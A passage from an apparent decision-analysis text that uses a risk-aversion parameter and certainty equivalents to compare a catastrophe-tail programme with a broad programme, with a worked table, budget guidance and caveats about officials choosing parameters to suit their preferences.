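| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Expected v (k = 0) | 78.0 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| k = 0.005 | 75.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
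| k = 0.01 | 72.3 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| k = 0.02 | 65.2 | 70.6 | 68.3 |

The ranking of the two programmes reverses at about k = 0.01, where an even chance of catastrophe or a good world is as good as a certain outcome worth 38. The official can therefore choose between them without understanding exponential functions, by deciding what certain outcome she would accept in place of that gamble. If she would accept one worth less than 38, she should choose the tail programme, and if she would insist on more, the broad one.

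The procedure prevents double counting because caution enters only in the fourth step. The percentages in the last step are for information and do not enter the scores again. Unlike the certainty equivalents, they show ministers and the public that the broad programme leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged.

The same table also helps in setting the budget. When k is constant, taking the same number of points from every outcome lowers the certainty equivalent by that number. A programme's gain over doing nothing is therefore the largest uniform sacrifice worth making for it. As k rises from 0 to 0.02, this limit rises from 2.4 to 5.4 points for the tail programme and falls from 4.0 to about 3.1 for the broad one. If either programme would take 3.5 points from every outcome, only the broad programme is worth funding at k = 0, and only the tail programme at k = 0.02. If the catastrophe is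 extinction, the analyst has to recalculate, subtracting the sacrifice only from the outcomes that people survive. In either case, someone still has to estimate how many points of v the money would have produced elsewhere.

This takes more work than calculating a single column of expected net benefits. The analyst must elicit v by introspection, and the certainty equivalents can look more precise than the answers they are based on, so she should recalculate the table with other plausible scores for the impaired world.

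Officials can also misuse a range. If they see the switching point before they commit to a range, those who already favour the broad programme can choose k = 0.008, and those who favour the tail programme can choose k = 0.012. Publishing the range in advance makes this harder, though people can still argue about v instead.

Another drawback of using k at all is that a cautious funder who weights probabilities instead may rank the programmes differently. The analyst can add a row for rank-dependent scores, but each extra row makes the table harder to use. If there is no agreed lower limit on the value of the worst outcome, she should produce the table for at least two limits. If the ranking changes between them, the official will have to decide how bad extinction is before deciding how cautious to be.
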